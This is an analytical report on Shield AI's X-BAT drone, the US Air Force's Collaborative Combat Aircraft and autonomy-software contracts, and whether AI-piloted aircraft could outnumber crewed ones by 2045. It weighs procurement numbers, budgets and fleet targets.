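In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reported that the company still planned a first flight before the end of the year. A slip of a few months is normal for a new aircraft, and Tseng is sensibly cautious about the tests. "I'll be happy to fly two inches off the ground," he said of the first flight.

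The later dates are more doubtful. Under the plan officials described in April, X-BAT will stay vertical in its first free flights, rising from the trailer, moving around and reattaching. Shield AI will then have less than three years to make it tip into level flight and back, add weapons and sensors, fix what goes wrong and prepare a few aircraft for real missions.

The production schedule hasn't changed, even though operational use has slipped by a year. Shield AI would therefore be expanding its factory while still learning what to change in the aircraft. The same overlap led the F-35 programme to pay for modifications to jets it had already built. Even before the latest delay, Trevithick (2026) called the timeline "extremely ambitious" in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*.

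Shield AI is planning a factory that can build 150 X-BATs a year. With an airframe life of ten years, that would sustain a fleet of about 1,500. That would be large for a fighter fleet, but it would use only a tiny fraction of the million AI pilots Tseng wants to sell.

### The Navy's money

X-BAT's main sponsor is the US Navy, through an effort called Runway Independent Maritime Expeditionary Strike (RIMES). A destroyer fires its missiles from a fixed number of launch tubes, and its crew can't reload them at sea fast enough for a long fight. A reusable aircraft could come back for more weapons. In February 2026, the Navy asked for one that could operate from ships without large flight decks and deliver 1,000-pound-class weapons at least 1,400 nautical miles one way.

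X-BAT's target range covers that distance one way but not the 2,800-nautical-mile round trip, so after a strike that far away it would have to refuel in the air or land somewhere else. The design leaves room for a refuelling probe, but Shield AI doesn't plan to fit one at first.

The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced $50 million for X-BAT in August. The Navy added $150 million in October. Shield AI promised to match both sums, which brings the total to $400 million, according to Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026). That is 40% of the $1 billion estimate. After its latest funding round, Shield AI can probably afford the rest.

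This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. The $150 million came from a Pentagon programme that helps make American weapons suitable for export, and both awards pay for development. RIMES had already backed a competitor, the hybrid-electric Atlas from Mach Industries and Whisper Aero. The Air Force isn't investing in X-BAT. Penney advised the Air Force to let the Navy pay for the experiment and to buy the aircraft later if it works.

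### Why Shield AI sets X-BAT apart from CCA

At the unveiling, Shield AI offered X-BAT "as a drone wingman or as a standalone asset". The Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to serve as wingmen. By June 2026 the company's emphasis had changed, and in Aviation Week's *Shield AI Distances X-Bat From CCA Market Segment*, Ryan Tseng, Brandon's brother and co-founder, put X-BAT in a different class from CCAs.

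X-BAT does differ technically from the Air Force's first two CCAs, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, which use small Williams engines. The FQ-44's engine produces about 4,000 pounds of thrust, roughly a seventh as much as X-BAT's F110. Shield AI says X-BAT is about twice the size of the CCAs on the market, with weapons bays about as big as the F-35's. Those bays could hold 2,000-pound-class weapons, whereas the first CCAs mainly carry air-to-air missiles of around 350 pounds. The first CCAs also need runways and rely on a crewed fighter to direct them, while X-BAT would carry the sensors to find its own targets.

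Shield AI probably also has a commercial reason to distinguish X-BAT from CCAs. Tirpak reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants CCAs to cost substantially less than the service first expected, and X-BAT's $27 million price is close to that original estimate. The price looks better next to an F-35's than next to a cheap wingman's. Greet still expects Shield AI to offer X-BAT for the second round of CCA purchases, however.

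Working alone makes the software's job much harder. A wingman can rely on the human in the fighter beside it to decide who is hostile. X-BAT may have to decide this itself after jamming has cut its link, and Browne and colleagues doubt software can do that. Harris says X-BAT could attack an assigned type of target in an assigned area once two different kinds of sensor had identified it, which would help against a decoy that fools only one of them. The hover tests planned for early 2027 won't show whether this two-sensor check works.

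## How many AI-piloted aircraft air forces are buying

X-BAT has not yet flown, but the US Air Force is already buying smaller uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The CCA programme has production contracts and published targets, so it is a better guide than X-BAT to how many AI pilots an air force wants.

### From a planning figure to production

In March 2023 Frank Kendall told Air Force planners to assume a fleet of 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), with two for each of 200 future fighters (now called the F-47) and two for each of 300 F-35s. He gave them this round number to plan bases, training and maintenance, before the Air Force had set a purchase goal. By May 2025 it had set one, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs* gives as more than 1,000.

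In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes, passing over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October, and the company stressed that the aircraft had flown semi-autonomously from the start (Losey 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

Production contracts for both aircraft came in June 2026, four months early. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's plan for over 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. In September he told a conference that at least 500 would be in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

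Most of those 500 have no funding yet. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying CCAs in 2027, which would pay for 33 at its original estimate of about $30 million each. To reach 500, it would then have to buy nearly 120 a year under the next four budgets, at about $3.5 billion a year. Officials say each aircraft costs less than $30 million, but the yearly budget would still have to grow a great deal.

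Australia started earlier but is buying far fewer. In December 2025 it ordered six operational MQ-28 Ghost Bats, Boeing's equivalent of a CCA, to join roughly 100 crewed fighters.

### What "semi-autonomous" means

A person in a crewed fighter or at a ground station gives a CCA basic directions, and software carries them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* distinguishes two kinds of software. Flight autonomy gets the aircraft to take off, follow a set path and land. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out an order, for example by rerouting around a no-fly zone.

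Suppose a fighter pilot tells two CCAs to patrol 50 miles ahead and report any aircraft they find. Mission software, rather than a person at the controls, then picks their routes, keeps them apart, points their sensors and changes the plan if a threat appears. A human still decides whether to fire. In a February 2026 test, a person on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, and software from Collins Aerospace turned the commands into manoeuvres.

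CCAs therefore have AI pilots by Tseng's definition, which allows a human to assign the job. But Kendall said in 2024 that they go home by default when they lose their link. If so, they are less independent than the aircraft Tseng describes.

*New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a CCA fired a real AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in July 2026. A Ghost Bat had already shot down a target drone with an AMRAAM in December 2025. These tests show that an uncrewed jet can carry and launch the missile, but they provide little evidence about whether software can tell friend from enemy, because testers control what is flying over the range.

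Teamwork with crewed fighters came later. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working towards a true teaming demonstration, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). An F-22 pilot then directed an FQ-44A in flight. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation a few weeks later, on 26 October.

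The aircraft in that formation also practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). These tactics are closer to a CCA's intended role than the X-62A's dogfights were, since the first CCAs will mostly carry extra missiles for the fighters they accompany.

### Buying the software separately

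The Air Force buys the CCA's mission software separately from the aircraft. It owns a technical standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that every supplier must follow, so any approved program should run on any CCA.

In June 2026 the Air Force put six companies in a pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. It gave production money to Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, which will compete in two six-month rounds, and it expects to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to the people who operate it. For six years, it can buy licences from any company in the pool.

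Shield AI's share of this is a production contract, as the company announced, but the money covers the first six-month round, and the company could still lose the main role.

Shield AI is also competing with Anduril, which makes the aircraft that Shield AI's Hivemind software has been flying. Hivemind first flew the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert in February 2026 and completed every planned test point, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Cranny-Evans (2026) reports in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* that the jet switched in mid-air to Anduril's own software, Lattice, during those trials. The Air Force benefits because it can change software suppliers without changing aircraft, but this also means Shield AI can't count on remaining the supplier.

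Software will fly the CCAs whoever wins the contest. The contest also addresses a complaint Tseng made to the Senate in 2023, that Pentagon programmes treated software as an afterthought, because the Air Force is paying for the software separately and based on results.

### CCAs as a share of the fighter fleet

In 2025 the Air Force told Congress that it needed 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035. If it had that many, 500 CCAs would make up about 24% of the combined fleet, and 1,000 would make up about 39%. CCAs would be a majority only if the Air Force had more than 1,558 of them.

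The Air Force has since raised its target for crewed aircraft. Its earlier estimate of 1,558 was for a "low-risk" force, one that could meet its commitments without much strain. *USAF Needs ‘1,509 Combat-Ready Jets’ by 2035* (Gray, 2026) reports that the October 2026 estimate is 1,723 for low risk and 1,509 for moderate risk.

| Crewed fighters | Share with 500 CCAs | Share with 1,000 CCAs |
|---|---|---|
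| 1,271 (estimated fleet in 2026) | 28% | 44% |
| 1,509 (moderate risk, 2026 report) | 25% | 40% |
| 1,558 (low risk, 2025 report) | 24% | 39% |
| 1,723 (low risk, 2026 report) | 22% | 37% |

The crewed targets are unfunded goals. The 2025 report described its number as a desired inventory, not a procurement target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). Reaching it would mean buying about 100 F-35s a year, and the Air Force has never bought more than 48, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s New Fighter Goal*. In 2018 the service published a similar plan for a larger force but never asked for the money. The Air Force will probably fall short again, but 1,000 CCAs would not be a majority even if the crewed fleet stayed at its present size.

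Tseng's forecast covers more than fighters, and the Air Force has roughly 5,000 aircraft, including transports, tankers, trainers and helicopters. It also plans to have 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, cheaper successors to the Reaper, by 2032. Together with the CCAs, these presumably make up the 1,000 new autonomous aircraft in Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*. If the rest of the fleet stayed the same size, they would be about one aircraft in six. Their share of flying hours would be smaller, because uncrewed jets can stay in storage in peacetime while human pilots have to keep practicing.

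### Could CCAs outnumber crewed fighters by 2045?

Tseng now gives 2040–2045 as his date for AI pilots flying most military aircraft, which leaves time for fleet numbers to change. If the Air Force reached 500 CCAs in 2032 and then bought 100 a year, it would have 1,800 by 2045, assuming none crashed or wore out. That is more than its highest target for crewed fighters.

But some will wear out, so in the long run the size of a fleet is the number bought each year multiplied by the number of years each lasts. If a CCA lasts ten years, buying 100 a year sustains a fleet of 1,000. To keep more than 1,723, the Air Force would have to buy about 175 a year, which would cost about $5 billion a year at the original price.

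That is a lot of money, but the crewed fighters the Air Force wants would cost more than $15 billion a year. It could probably afford to make most of its fighters AI-piloted by 2045, but so far it has asked for about 1,000 CCAs.

### Counting small drones

If small drones count as military aircraft, most military aircraft are already uncrewed. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said in November 2025 that the US Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years, about 200 times the number of aircraft in the US Air Force. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025.

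Humans still fly most of these drones. An FPV pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers over a radio link or a long fibre-optic cable. On some drones, the pilot can pick a target on the screen and software steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the software company Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 kits that do this, enough for less than 1% of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies sell similar kits, so the real share was higher, but remote control was still normal.

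A typical Russian Shahed flies without a human steering it, but it mostly follows coordinates loaded before launch, so its software is an autopilot rather than an AI pilot. Many cruise missiles work similarly, and the U.S. Air Force intends to buy nearly 28,000 cheap ones over five years. Counting them as AI-piloted aircraft would very quickly produce the majority Tseng forecasts, but by that standard the Tomahawks of the 1980s were AI-piloted too.

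Stassis (2026) reports in *Vengeance and Fury* that Meink said American special operators would be able to use thousands of autonomous one-way attack drones by 2032. Tseng's numbers could grow fastest with these drones, because they are cheap and copying their AI pilot software costs almost nothing.

The world's armed forces have roughly 50,000 conventional aircraft, nearly all of them crewed. If one in twenty of the Army's million drones had an AI pilot, there would be about as many AI-piloted drones as conventional aircraft. Remotely piloted drones would still far outnumber both, so AI would not yet fly most military aircraft.

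### Is every modern military proclaiming a million-drone army?

Tseng's five-year forecast runs to 2031, but several countries had arguably fulfilled it before he made it. President Zelensky promised in December 2023 that Ukraine would build a million drones the following year. President Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. The US Army made its announcement a few months before Tseng's interview.

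These figures are totals of drones built or bought over a period, so none of the three countries necessarily has a million on hand. Ukraine uses up many of its drones soon after they arrive.

Countries that are not at war have aimed lower. Taiwan, which has more reason than most to expect an invasion, announced plans in 2025 to buy nearly 50,000 drones over the following two years. Britain's 2025 defence review proposed that the army's mix of equipment be 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable uncrewed systems and 40% single-use weapons such as shells, missiles and attack drones. The review did not set a target of a million drones, but its proposed mix is fairly close to Tseng's view of the future.

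Britain could afford a million small drones, which would cost $2 billion at $2,000 each. But drones go out of date within months as jamming improves, so a country at peace would be stockpiling models that might not work when it needed them. It would do better to pay for factories that could build a million in a crisis.

"Every" is too strong. New Zealand has fewer than 10,000 regular military personnel, so a million drones would be more than 100 per person. By 2031, most large militaries that fear a major war could plausibly have announced a goal of a million drones, but few are likely to promise a million AI pilots.

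### Why the Air Force plans to keep its pilots

Breaking Defense's *Air Force needs hundreds more fighters, service says* reports that the Air Force, in its 2025 fighter plan, calls CCAs "not a replacement for manned fighter aircraft". The plan's targets for crewed fighters exclude CCAs because they are meant to be in addition to those fighters.

Meink's speech in September 2026 fits this less well. He expects CCAs to do many of the missions that crewed fighters do today. If they can do so at a third of the price of an F-35, someone in the Pentagon will eventually suggest buying fewer F-35s. Aviation Week's *USAF Outlines New Fighter Goals, May Eye Bombers, CCAs For Help* already hints at this, suggesting that CCAs may help the Air Force meet its fighter goal.

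Congress may not let the Air Force replace crewed fighters with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). American law sets a minimum number of fighters and defines a fighter as an aircraft with one or two crew members. As of September 2026, the House and Senate versions of the next defence bill both excluded CCAs from the count. The House version would require at least 1,558 crewed fighters by the end of 2035. The Air Force could still add any number of CCAs, but it couldn't use them to shrink the crewed fleet below the minimum.

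Crewed fighters also stay in service for decades. The Air Force's fighters are about 27 years old on average, and a jet delivered in 2035 would reach that age in 2062. The Air National Guard, the part-time force that states share with the federal government, expects to keep 24 squadrons of F-16s, F-15EXs and F-35s "well beyond 2045". AI could still fly those jets if the Air Force refitted them, as DARPA has done with an F-16, but the fighter plan doesn't include that.

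A pilot shortage helps Tseng's case. In 2024 the Air Force was about 1,900 pilots short of the 19,136 it said it needed, and it has missed its target for training new ones. Adding several hundred crewed fighters would make the shortage worse. CCAs need operators and mechanics, but they don't each need a pilot with years of flight training.

Tseng blames slow procurement for the delay to his forecast, but the CCA programme doesn't fit that explanation well. It went from prototype to production contracts in 26 months, whereas the F-22 and F-35 each took 14 years to get from full-scale development into service. The Air Force still plans to have more crewed fighters than CCAs. If it could buy every aircraft it plans to buy tomorrow, it would add about 1,000 CCAs and several hundred crewed fighters to its fleet.

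What Tseng calls slowness is partly disagreement. Air Force leaders think they need human pilots in most of their fighters, and faster purchasing wouldn't change that. They may change their minds after squadrons have flown Collaborative Combat Aircraft for a few years, particularly if the software passes safety and identification tests it hasn't yet undergone. But the jets they order in the meantime will still be flying in 2045.
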